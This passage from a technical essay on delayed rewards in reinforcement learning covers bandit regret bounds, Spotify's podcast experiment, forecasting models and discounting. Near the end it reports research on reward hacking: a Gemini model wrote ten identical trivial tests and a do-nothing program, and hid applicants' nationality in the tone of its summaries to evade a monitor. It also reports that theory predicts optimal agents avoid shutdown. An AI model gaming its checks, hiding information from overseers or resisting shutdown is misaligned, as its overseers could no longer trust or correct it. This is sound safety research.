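where *n* is the number of rounds, *f*(*n*) is the guarantee without delay, and *G* is the expected largest number of missing rewards across all actions. For many algorithms, *f* grows with the square root of *n*, and the right-hand side simplifies to √(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n*). With 99 missing rewards, the guarantee is ten times worse, however long the learner continues.

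The method behind this bound runs many copies of the original algorithm. Each copy waits for its own reward before it acts again, so when 99 rewards are still to arrive, the method needs a hundred copies, and each learns from only about a hundredth of the rounds. The stochastic method can avoid this waste because any result for an action is as informative as any other, whereas in an adversarial problem a late result may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

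Both bounds are upper limits for particular algorithms. Joulani and colleagues believed the contrast between adding and multiplying was real, but they had matching lower limits only for problems in which the learner also sees what the other actions would have earned. They did not show that the multiplication is unavoidable for bandits.

Both bounds depend on the number of missing rewards, so they measure delay in rounds rather than days. If the adviser makes one recommendation a month and always sees the last profit before making the next, no rewards are missing and the delay adds no regret. If it advises a thousand shops a day, 30,000 rewards are missing and the limit on the added regret rises to $1.8 million. Howson and colleagues give the example of a recommender that makes thousands of suggestions a second to users who take minutes or days to respond. At a thousand suggestions a second,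 a ten-minute wait is a delay of 600,000 rounds.

Regret doesn't account for the calendar time that delays add. The monthly adviser needs more than eight years to make a hundred recommendations, even though its regret is no higher than if each profit had arrived immediately.

The stochastic bound is weaker when there are many actions, because it adds up the missing rewards for each of them. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, later work removed this dependence on the number of actions. Their paper deals with *linear bandits*, where *n* now stands for the number of features that describe each action. The expected loss, which the learner tries to keep low, is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights, so trying one action also provides information about others.

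Howson and colleagues had shown that delay adds a term proportional to *n*^(3/2) times the average delay. This was already an improvement on earlier bounds, in which the cost of delay kept growing with the number of rounds. Schlisselberg and colleagues removed the number of features from the term altogether, provided that the delay doesn't depend on how good the result is. Over *T* rounds with *K* actions, their regret is at most of the order of

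√(*nT* log(*KT*)) + *D*

where *D* is the average delay of the slowest action. With 100 features and an average delay of 30 rounds, the added term falls from a multiple of 30,000 to a multiple of 30.

The improvement is smaller if the delay depends on the result, as when a shop takes longer to verify a large sale than to register a click. The rewards that arrive first are then an unrepresentative sample. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the added term grows to √*n* times *D*, or a multiple of 300 in the example, and that no algorithm can do much better. This increase doesn't occur in ordinary bandits without features. The delay still makes only a one-off addition to the regret, and the learner still gains nothing by planning its later actions.

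### A sixty-day reward at Spotify

*Impatient Bandits* studies a delayed reward at the audio streaming company Spotify. The reward for recommending a podcast is the number of days on which the user listens to it during the sixty days after discovering it. Spotify can't observe this reward for any podcast released in the last two months, but that is when it most needs to learn which users the podcast suits.

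The paper's mathematical model separates the passage of time from the number of decisions. Each day, the system makes one recommendation to each of *m* new users. If a user's early listening doesn't help predict the final reward, waiting adds a term proportional to *d*/*T* to the average regret per user, where *d* is the delay in days and *T* is the number of days the system has been running. Having more users per day doesn't reduce this term, because no rewards arrive from anyone for the first sixty days. Across all *mT* users, the added regret is proportional to *dm*, the number of recommendations made during one waiting period, so it is again proportional to the number of missing rewards.

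Someone who returns to a podcast several times in the first week will probably keep listening. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the histories of earlier podcasts and used it to estimate the sixty-day total from the days observed so far. On a separate set of 200 podcasts, the model's estimates were fairly accurate after ten days.

In simulations with Spotify data, a bandit algorithm that used these estimates did almost as well as an imaginary one that saw all sixty days immediately. Without the knowledge from earlier podcasts, it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited for the full reward. An algorithm that used only whether the user came back the next day also did poorly, because that was a weak substitute for the sixty-day reward.

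Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users, randomly assigning each to one of two ways of ranking a shelf of podcasts they had not heard before. Both versions ranked a podcast by the probability that the user would try it, multiplied by the number of days they could then be expected to listen over the next sixty. The control version estimated the number of listening days only from discoveries at least sixty days old and gave newer podcasts a default value. The other version also used partial listening histories.

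| Change compared with waiting for the full reward | Recently released podcasts | All podcasts on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | About 2% more | Almost none |
| Podcasts tried, per recommendation shown | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over sixty days, per recommendation shown | Over 50% more | 7% more |

Both versions pursued the same sixty-day goal, so the gains measure how much Spotify had been losing by waiting for information. This is strong evidence that waiting can substantially worsen results, but weaker evidence for the bandit algorithm as a whole, because the tested version did not deliberately try podcasts with uncertain appeal in order to learn about them.

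The control version treats each recommendation as a separate one-step problem, a choice that came from earlier work at Spotify. The researchers started with a general multi-step model, then simplified it on the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction mainly by helping users form habits with individual podcasts. The simplification seems reasonable for a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts, but less so if the app recommends the same podcast again during the sixty days.

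### Training on forecasts

Some of the clearest one-step problems with distant outcomes come from forecasting. A model reads a question and some news, states a probability, and receives a score once the outcome is known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

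In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. All the questions had already resolved, so the training program could reveal each outcome without waiting. It went through the questions in date order, gave the model headlines from before a chosen date, and used each question only once because the model would otherwise have memorised the outcomes.

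On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190. The original model scored 0.215, and o1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices were much more accurate than all three, with a score of 0.151.

The difficulties in this study came more from the randomness of events than from how far in the future they were. Standard GRPO divides the differences between rewards by the spread of rewards within each group of responses. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90 percent and 100 percent. The 100 percent forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90 percent forecast scores better on average, as it should. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 100 percent forecast comes out ahead on average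 because the event happens nine times out of ten.

Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. Without extra safeguards, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3 percent of its forecasts within ten points of 0 or 100 percent. When they removed the division, the figure was 7.9 percent, but the model sometimes produced garbled text. Waiting for outcomes caused neither problem, since the training program already had them.

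*Future-as-Label* used the same approach with questions generated from news reports. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about events days to several weeks ahead, and again collected all the outcomes before training. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training.

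These two systems learned from outcomes that came weeks after the forecast date, without waiting for any of them. Using past events is faster, but information from after the forecast date can slip into the model's prompt. Turtel and colleagues used another language model to look for such leaks in their 2025 test set. Waiting for real events removes the problem, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast.

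FutureWorld does wait for outcomes. At 20:00 each day, it collects 500 questions about events due to resolve the next day, and the model makes four forecasts for each. The program saves the forecasts along with the searches that led to them. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues had to modify their training software to store unfinished records and return to them later, but they kept GRPO as the learning method, as one would expect from the gradient formula.

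They trained three open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version of every model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved over the eight days, and the forecast probabilities came closer to how often events happened. Eight days of training on three small models is limited evidence, but it shows that models can learn from rewards that arrive a day late.

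The wait also meant losing some questions. Over five days of observation, FutureWorld could not find outcomes for about 36 percent of the questions at the scheduled time. It discarded those questions, even though some of the answers would have appeared a day or two later.

FutureWorld's forecasters are not strictly one-step learners, because they have to search the web at least once before they answer. Searching is useful. In a study cited by Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) in *Do Your Own Research*, training improved a model's forecasting score by 7 points when the prompt included research, but by only 3 points without it. The researchers in that study gathered the material before training, whereas Afifi and colleagues trained a model to do its own research. It had up to ten turns to search, read pages or look up financial data before submitting a probability. The team used 2,113 resolved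 Polymarket questions and blocked information from after a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the event resolved.

The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 later questions (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. All five did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.185 before training and 0.128 after training, which is better evidence that training helped.

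| System | From forecast to outcome | Did training wait? | Own actions behind each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Varies by question | No | 1 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Days to several weeks | No | 1 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 7 to 90 days | No | Up to 10 |
| FutureWorld | About a day | Yes | At least 2 |

The number of actions in the last column depends on what the model does before it submits a forecast, not on how long the event then takes. In the study by Afifi and colleagues, training reduced the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25, though the events were just as far in the future.

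## How delay itself can change what is learned

A late reward for one action leads to the same update as an immediate one if the training program counts the whole reward, gives it the same value whenever it arrives, and applies it to the policy that chose the action. Training systems often fail to meet one of these conditions. The pricing adviser may then learn to recommend prices that bring rewards quickly, even though each reward still depends on a single recommendation.

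### Discounting by the day or by the decision

Suppose the adviser can recommend a sale price, which brings a gain of $1,000 after one day, or a steady price, which brings a gain of $1,500 after thirty days. Which price training favours depends on how the program discounts delayed gains.

The standard model for actions that take different amounts of time is the *semi-Markov decision process*. It gives an action *a* in a situation *s* the value

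*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ^τ *V*(*s*′)]

where *R* is the reward that arrives while the action runs, τ is the time until the next decision, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the situation the agent then faces. The formula raises the discount factor γ to the power of the elapsed time, so a wait of thirty days multiplies whatever follows by γ³⁰, even if the agent decides nothing in the meantime. Rewards inside *R* shrink in the same way, according to when they arrive. The adviser has no further decision to make, so the value of a price is its gain multiplied by γ once for each day of waiting.

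| Daily discount factor | Gain of 1 after 1 day | Gain of 1.5 after 30 days | Price that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.11 | Steady price |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 | Sale price |

The two prices are worth the same when 1.5 × γ³⁰ = γ, so the discount factor γ is about 0.986. With a lower factor, the adviser learns to give up the larger gain.

Daily factors like these discount later rewards far more steeply than an ordinary preference for early money does. An interest rate of 5 percent a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.99987, and with that factor the steady price still counts as 1.49. A factor of 0.99 may suit the steps of a short maze, but if a developer applies it to days, a reward one year away keeps less than 3 percent of its value.

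The ranking depends on the difference between the two waits, so adding 30 days to both would not change the choice. Doubling them, to 2 and 60 days, would double the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the values would then be 0.98 and 0.82, and the sale price would rank higher.

Uncertain timing also affects a reward's value, because the formula averages the discounted rewards, not the waits. At a daily discount factor of 0.95, a reward that always takes thirty days keeps 21 percent of its value. A reward that takes ten days half the time and fifty days the other half has the same average wait but keeps 34 percent. Training with calendar discounting therefore favours actions whose rewards sometimes arrive early over equally good actions whose rewards always take a month.

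A program can instead discount by decision, raising the discount factor to the number of decisions between an action and its reward. The adviser makes one decision whichever price it picks, so both gains get the same weight, and the steady price has the higher discounted value at any factor above zero.

*Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for *options*, which are courses of action that an agent selects as a whole and then follows for many steps. With a factor of 0.99 per step, ordinary discounting reduces the outcome of a hundred-step option to 37 percent of its value. An agent that plans with options therefore still discounts outcomes by the number of individual steps. The paper replaces the single factor with three: one for rewards that arrive while an option is running, one for the time an option takes before the next decision,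 and one for each decision.

If the factor for elapsed time is 1, an option's length no longer affects how much the agent values the situation at the end of it. Uncertain durations also stop adding random variation to the agent's estimates. However, the agent no longer maximises the time-discounted reward, which is an error if the developers wanted early rewards for their own sake but an improvement if the discount was only a mathematical convenience.

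bsuite contains a small task for this problem, the *discounting chain*, which Osband and colleagues designed to highlight issues with the discounting horizon. The agent plays 1,000 episodes, and the test records its average regret. With the adviser's numbers, a clean test of this kind would let the agent choose once and then wait thirty steps, with 1 arriving after the first step or 1.5 after the last. An agent that had learned perfectly what each choice earns, but discounted by 0.95 per step, would still lose 0.5 in every episode.

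The umbrella task would not reveal this fault, because both possible results arrive at the end of the episode and discounting shrinks them equally. An agent can fail that task because the program can't trace the reward back to the first action, but an agent can fail the discounting chain even when the program traces every reward correctly.

### A discount that counts turns

Discounting by decision is harmless for the adviser because it always makes one decision. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *ProCredit* that it is not always harmless for an agent that can choose how many actions to take. They trained language models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes tasks by calling tools. In each *turn*, the model writes an action, the tools run, and the model sees the result. Automatic checks at the end determine whether the task is complete.

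ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. A turn's credit includes its own reward, all later rewards in the same attempt, and the final score for success. The researchers compared a version without discounting to one that multiplied later rewards by 0.95 for each turn of delay. With the discount, the first turn of a successful twenty-turn attempt receives 38 percent of the final score, and the first turn of a thirty-turn one receives 23 percent.

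The effect is easiest to see in groups where every attempt at a task succeeded, because the attempts then have the same total score. The program still compares their turns. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 94.1, 94.2 and 91.9 percent of these groups for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, the shortest attempt had the highest average in only 5.0, 6.3 and 15.5 percent of groups.

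They call this a "length tax" and prove that adding a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by (1 − γ) times the discounted rewards still to come, which is 5 percent of those rewards when γ is 0.95. The loss is the same whether the extra turn is idle or a useful check of the agent's own work.

After training with the discount, the two smaller models took 9 and 20 percent fewer turns than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Without it, the length of their attempts stayed close to GRPO's. The shorter attempts also succeeded less often:

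| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed without discount | Tasks completed at 0.95 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the results for the discounted version of the largest model varied a lot between runs. A further experiment makes the explanation more convincing. Ma and colleagues applied the discount only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, so it could do little except reward shorter attempts. The 9-billion model still fell to 73.6 percent, although the 4-billion model was unaffected.

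According to the paper, the losses come from medium and hard tasks, where the agent learns to skip necessary steps. The 9-billion-parameter model's results on hard tasks fit this explanation, since it went from 31.2 to 24.1 turns while its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent. But its success rate on easy tasks also fell, from 95.2 to 88.6 percent.

This discount applies per turn, no matter how long the turn lasts. An agent that waits a week for an email reply within a single turn has its later rewards reduced by 5 percent, while an agent that makes seven quick checks in a minute, each in its own turn, has them reduced by 30 percent. ProCredit is therefore evidence that discounting shortens the series of actions a model learns to take, but we can't tell from it whether the model came to prefer results that arrive in fewer days. If the adviser's whole reply is one turn, a per-turn discount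 has no effect on a thirty-day wait.

### Windows that close too early

To avoid waiting indefinitely, a developer can set an *outcome window*, the period after an action within which results count towards that action's reward. If the shop stops counting after seven days, the sale price scores 1 and the steady price scores 0. This cutoff is equivalent to a discount factor of 1 up to the seventh day and 0 from then on. The steady price does better under a daily discount factor of 0.95, where it scores 0.32.

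Advertisers faced this problem early, because a purchase or other action they hope for, called a *conversion*, can follow long after the advertisement that prompted it. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) noted that conversions can happen up to a month after a user sees the advertisement, and proposed modelling the delay explicitly. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) applied the same framework to a bandit problem in which clicks appear within seconds but sales take hours or days. Each advertisement in such a model is a one-step problem, so the difficulty does not come from a chain of the system's own actions.

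A short window can miss many conversions. In logs from the advertising company Criteo, 30 percent of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half came after more than a day and 13 percent after more than two weeks, according to *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020). A developer would have to wait at least two weeks to label about 90 percent of the examples correctly. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) found that 58.7 percent of conversions in a later Criteo dataset came on the first day, with the rest spread over the following month.

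A window that misses late results doesn't necessarily change which action looks best. The rate that the program records for an action is

recorded rate = true rate × share of successes that arrive in time

If the window catches 60 percent of every action's successes, all the recorded rates are too low but their order is correct. The order can change when some actions take longer to succeed than others. Suppose 10 percent of people who click on an advertisement for shoes buy a pair, nine tenths of them within a week. Of those who click on an advertisement for a sofa, 15 percent buy it, but only four tenths of them within a week. A seven-day window records 9 percent for the shoes and 6 percent for the sofa, so a system trained on these rates will show the shoe advertisement to more people.

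More data doesn't correct the error, because every new batch contains it too. Such differences in delay are realistic, since *A Feedback Shift Correction* found that average delays varied among Criteo's campaigns.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured the effect of the window on about 16 million Criteo clicks. A label taken after twelve hours carried a little under half as much information about whether the user eventually converted as a label taken after thirty days. But a simple model trained on labels from short windows scored only about two points lower, on a hundred-point measure of how well it ranked the clicks, than one trained on the final labels. The gap closed at thirty days. A short window can therefore miss much of the information and still preserve most of a ranking, probably because many late conversions come from the same kinds of clicks as early ones. It could still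 mislead a developer who wants to compare an action that has quick results with one that has slow results.

A developer can correct the recorded rate by estimating how many successes are still to come. If only 40 percent of past sofa purchases happened within a week, dividing the recorded 6 percent by 0.4 recovers the true 15 percent. A related weighting method closed part of the gap in *Delay Complexity Dimension*. *TWICE* (2026) trains its prediction of the long-term conversion rate after a short observation window and uses later conversions only to update its model of the delay. These corrections depend on past delays predicting future ones well, which is a problem for a new kind of action. They also cannot recover results that arrive after the longest window anyone has observed.

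A system that stops recording outcomes too early can leave out late harm as well as late benefit. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) studies purchases that customers later return for a refund. It defines the *net conversion rate* as the probability of a purchase multiplied by the probability that no refund follows. If 10 percent of users buy one product and 40 percent of the buyers return it, the net rate is 6 percent. If 8 percent buy another and 10 percent of those buyers return it, the net rate is 7.2 percent. A system that stops recording before the refunds arrive will promote the first product.

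The result resembles what happened to Composer, which learned to make invalid tool calls because they let it avoid a negative reward. A system whose reward window closes before its failures appear has a similar incentive. It can learn to produce late failures without representing the window at all, because the actions that lead to them score well.

Discarding unfinished cases avoids wrongly counting them as failures, but it biases training toward outcomes that arrive quickly. FutureWorld, for example, drops forecasting questions that have no answer at the scheduled time, so its models learn more from events with prompt, easily found outcomes than from events whose outcomes take longer to establish.

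### Rewards from an outdated policy

Keeping the window open long enough to include the reward creates a different problem, because the developers may have updated the policy many times by then. The policy gradient requires *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the current version of the policy.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the effort of meeting this requirement in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab is Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion, which is usually clear at once. Even so, Cursor has to release each new version to users to see how it behaves, which takes one and a half to two hours. If the reward took thirty days to arrive, Cursor could either update once a month or keep updating every two hours and train on suggestions from a policy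 360 versions old.

The adviser shows what can go wrong with old data. Take the earlier example, in which $6 earns $460 a month on average and $5 earns $400. When the adviser made the recommendations, it chose each price half the time, but by the time the profits arrive, other updates have raised the probability of $6 to 90 percent. With the same kind of parameter as before, ∇log π is now 0.1 for $6 and −0.9 for $5. The correct average update for the current policy is

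0.9 × (460 − *b*) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (400 − *b*) × (−0.9) = 5.4

whatever the baseline *b*. But the old records contain equal numbers of both prices, so the program actually calculates

0.5 × (460 − *b*) × 0.1 + 0.5 × (400 − *b*) × (−0.9) = 0.4*b* − 157

With a baseline of $430, this comes to 15, which is in the right direction but nearly three times too large. With a baseline of $380, perhaps an average from a weaker season, it comes to −5, and training pushes the adviser away from the better price. If the data had been on-policy, the choice of baseline would not have caused these errors.

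The standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each record by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for $6 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for $5, which restore the correct update of 5.4. This works only if the program has stored the old probabilities. If the old policy chose $6 only 1% of the time, each $6 record gets a weight of 90, and a few lucky months can dominate the update. If the old policy never chose $6, there are no $6 records to weight, so the method can't correct the update.

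Many training methods limit the effect of such weights. In ProCredit, a good result stops raising an action's probability once that probability is more than 20 percent higher than it was when the model acted. A good month at $6 would therefore no longer affect the adviser, whose probability of choosing $6 has already risen by 80 percent. This limit keeps updates stable, but it can also prevent a late reward from having any effect.

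The world can also change during the wait. *A Feedback Shift Correction* points out that advertising campaigns change often, so a model that waits two weeks for reliable labels learns about campaigns that may have ended. Importance weights do not fix this, since they correct only for changes in the policy. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, longer windows always improved the results because the stored logs already contained every label. In a live system, waiting longer makes the labels more complete but also older.

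Outdated data can favour quick results when some results arrive sooner than others. Quick results arrive while the policy is still close to the one that acted, whereas slow results arrive after it has changed a lot, so they lose influence or add more noise. If every reward takes thirty days, all actions are affected equally, and the adviser learns more slowly or less accurately without becoming short-sighted. A program that throws away records older than a week in effect sets a seven-day outcome window, even if the developers never meant to limit how late a benefit could count.

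### Noise from unrelated events

A long wait also gives unrelated events time to affect the outcome. The weather, a competitor's sale or a road closure can affect a shop's monthly profit more than the adviser's price does. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that noisy, delayed feedback makes it hard to tell whether luck or an informed decision caused an outcome. They add that an agent's actions affect a smaller part of the outcome as its environment becomes more complex.

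Suppose unrelated events make daily profit vary independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of $20. The standard deviation of total profit grows with the square root of the number of days, so over thirty days it is about $110. If a promotion raises profit by $60 on the first day and does nothing afterwards, one day's figures are enough to notice the effect. With monthly figures, the program needs about 27 months with the promotion and 27 without it before the difference in average profit is twice its standard error.

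A later measurement can also make learning easier. The better price in the earlier example earns an extra $2 a day, or $60 over the month. To detect that difference with the same confidence, the program would need about 800 one-day records at each price, but only 27 thirty-day records, as before. The total effect grows in proportion to the length of the window, while the noise grows only with the square root of that length. A long window therefore helps when the effect keeps building, but only adds noise when the effect ends quickly.

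Rewards can be noisy even when they arrive immediately. Osband and colleagues repeat bsuite's simplest tasks with random noise in the rewards, including a bandit with immediate rewards whose eleven actions earn from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 10, an agent would need to try each of the two best actions about 80,000 times to tell them apart with the same confidence as in the shop examples.

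Random noise also doesn't favour either kind of action on average, because luck raises a slow action's reward as often as it lowers it. Noise affects an agent's horizon mostly through how developers respond to it. They can shorten the window or lower the discount factor, and both make training more stable by giving late results less weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that researchers tend to use fairly low discount factors because long horizons slow learning down. A baseline that accounts for the season or the weather would reduce the noise without giving late results less weight, since it can remove variation unrelated to the chosen price.

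### Why quick results usually win

Delay often favours quick results if it isn't corrected for, because the results missing from the records at any moment are the late ones. Most programs count a missing gain or loss as zero, so an action with an early gain and a late loss looks better than it is, and one with an early loss and a late gain looks worse.

The bias would go the other way if the program filled in missing results too generously. Suppose it credited the adviser with 1.2 for every gain that had not yet arrived. After one day the steady price would look better than the sale price, but so would any price whose results came late, including one that eventually lost money. Training would then favour delaying results, which would not teach the adviser to look further ahead.

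Extending the window from a week to a month would teach the adviser to prefer the steady price. This change would come from the three additional weeks of results in the reward, not from the wait for them.

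## What changes when more of the agent's own actions shape the outcome

The pricing adviser can learn to prefer a price that pays off later, but it has no next move to prepare for. The shop manager takes a series of actions, and some of the early ones are worth taking only because of what it can do afterwards. Waiting longer for the outcome doesn't give the adviser's recommendation that kind of value.

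### Keeping options open

Suppose the manager has to sign with one of two suppliers on the first morning. The smaller supplier sells one product. The larger one sells three, and the manager will have room to stock one of them. Each product's worth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

The smaller supplier's product is worth 0.5 on average. If the manager signs with the larger supplier and then stocks the best of the three products, it receives the largest of three random numbers. The largest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.75 for three. The larger supplier is the better choice whenever it has the best of the four products, which happens in three cases out of four because each product is equally likely to be the best.

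Now suppose the larger supplier ships one of its three products at random. The delivered product is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the smaller supplier's, and each supplier has the higher expected worth in half of all cases. This holds whether delivery takes a day or a year, if both suppliers take equally long.

| Who chooses among the three products | Average worth of signing with the larger supplier | Share of cases in which it is the better choice |
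|---|---|---|
| The manager, which always finds the best one | 0.75 | 3 in 4 |
| The manager, which finds the best one half the time and otherwise picks at random | 0.625 | 5 in 8 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |

The middle row is typical of an agent partway through training. If the manager finds the best product with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random, the larger supplier is worth 0.5 + 0.25*q*. At the start of training *q* is close to 0, so the manager gains little reward from keeping its options open. This reward grows as its later choices improve, much as picking up a key becomes worthwhile once an agent reliably opens the door.

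Three in four is the share of possible tasks, each with fixed values for the four products. Within a single task, the manager learns whatever suits those values. If the smaller supplier's product is worth 0.9 and the other three are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, training will teach the manager to choose the smaller supplier and give up its options. If the values instead change every month and the manager sees them only after signing, the larger supplier is worth 0.75 a month on average and the smaller one 0.5, because the manager can respond to information it didn't have when it signed.

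Discounting can cancel this gain. Suppose the smaller supplier's product needs no further decision, while stocking one of the three takes one more. A discount per decision then multiplies the 0.75 by the discount factor. If that factor is below two thirds, the manager would learn to sign with the smaller supplier.

### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a general theory of this effect. They define the power of a situation *s* as how well the best possible policy could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

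POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front stops the measure from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

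Suppose the agent can move from *s* in one step to any of three end states, where it stays and collects that state's reward at every step. The best policy's future reward is γ / (1 − γ) times the largest of the three rewards, and the fraction at the front of the power formula cancels γ / (1 − γ). With the random values from the supplier example, the power of *s* is 0.75 at any discount factor. If *s* leads to only one end state, its power is 0.5.

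The argument that most reward functions favour keeping options open doesn't depend on the values being random. The values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 can be assigned to the four products in 24 different orders. The smaller supplier has the product worth 0.9 in 6 of these orders, and the larger supplier has it in the other 18. More generally, if one action's set of possible futures contains a copy of another's, every reward function that favours the smaller set has a counterpart, with some rewards swapped, that favours the larger one. At least half of all rearrangements therefore favour the larger set or neither.

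Turner and colleagues prove stronger results for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Its optimal policies tend to lead towards larger sets of end states and away from any single state it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Shutdown also puts the agent in a single state it can't leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. An agent with a discount factor of 0 doesn't have this tendency when rewards are independent, because it considers only the reward of the next state.

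An optimal agent sometimes chooses the action that gives it less power. In one of the paper's examples, one action lets the agent reach three end states, and the other lets it reach only two of those three. The first action gives more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra end state is the best one. Otherwise, it is a longer route to an end state that the other action also reaches.

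A more serious objection is that the theorems concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that developers don't choose reward functions at random. In their example, an agent can go left, where it can choose between two end states that are easy to find, or right, where it can choose among three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. Going right gives an optimal agent more power, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover those two actions, so it has more power if it goes left. The theory therefore supports predictions about very capable agents better than predictions about a model halfway through training.

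### Reward hacking across several steps

The best evidence about trained agents comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* calls reward hacking multi-step if at least two of the agent's steps are necessary for the high reward.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the method it introduces, MONA. Under ordinary training, a reward at a late step also counts towards the agent's earlier actions. MONA credits each action only with the reward for that step, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. In the two experiments with language models, both methods used the same rewards at the same steps, so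 they differed only in whether the later reward also shaped the earlier action.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those ten tests it passed. Gemini could therefore write easy tests without lowering its test score, and its program would then pass them more easily.

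After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was exploiting this. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

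Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected learning. However, the instruction doesn't explain the difference between the methods, because both models received it.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

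The ordinarily trained model scored above this limit, while the one trained with MONA scored about 0.4. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The ordinarily trained model had learned to write in a more negative tone about applicants from the nationality that was always rejected in the data. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone.

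Farquhar and colleagues also tested how much this trick depended on the model's own second action. They gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, which training did not change, and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy earned almost as much reward from the summaries as the trained model did, so the trick mainly exploited how Gemini already responded to a negative tone. The gap widened later in training, as the trained model's two steps adapted to each other and the second became better at reading what the first had hidden.

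Hidden information also reappeared under MONA when approval for a summary depended on the result of a frozen model's decision. The frozen model is part of the environment, so this reward depended on only one of the trained model's own actions. Rewarding a single action for its later outcome can therefore teach an agent to exploit whatever follows it. If the agent also takes a second action, it can also learn to use what the first one prepared.

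### A longer planning range in a small grid

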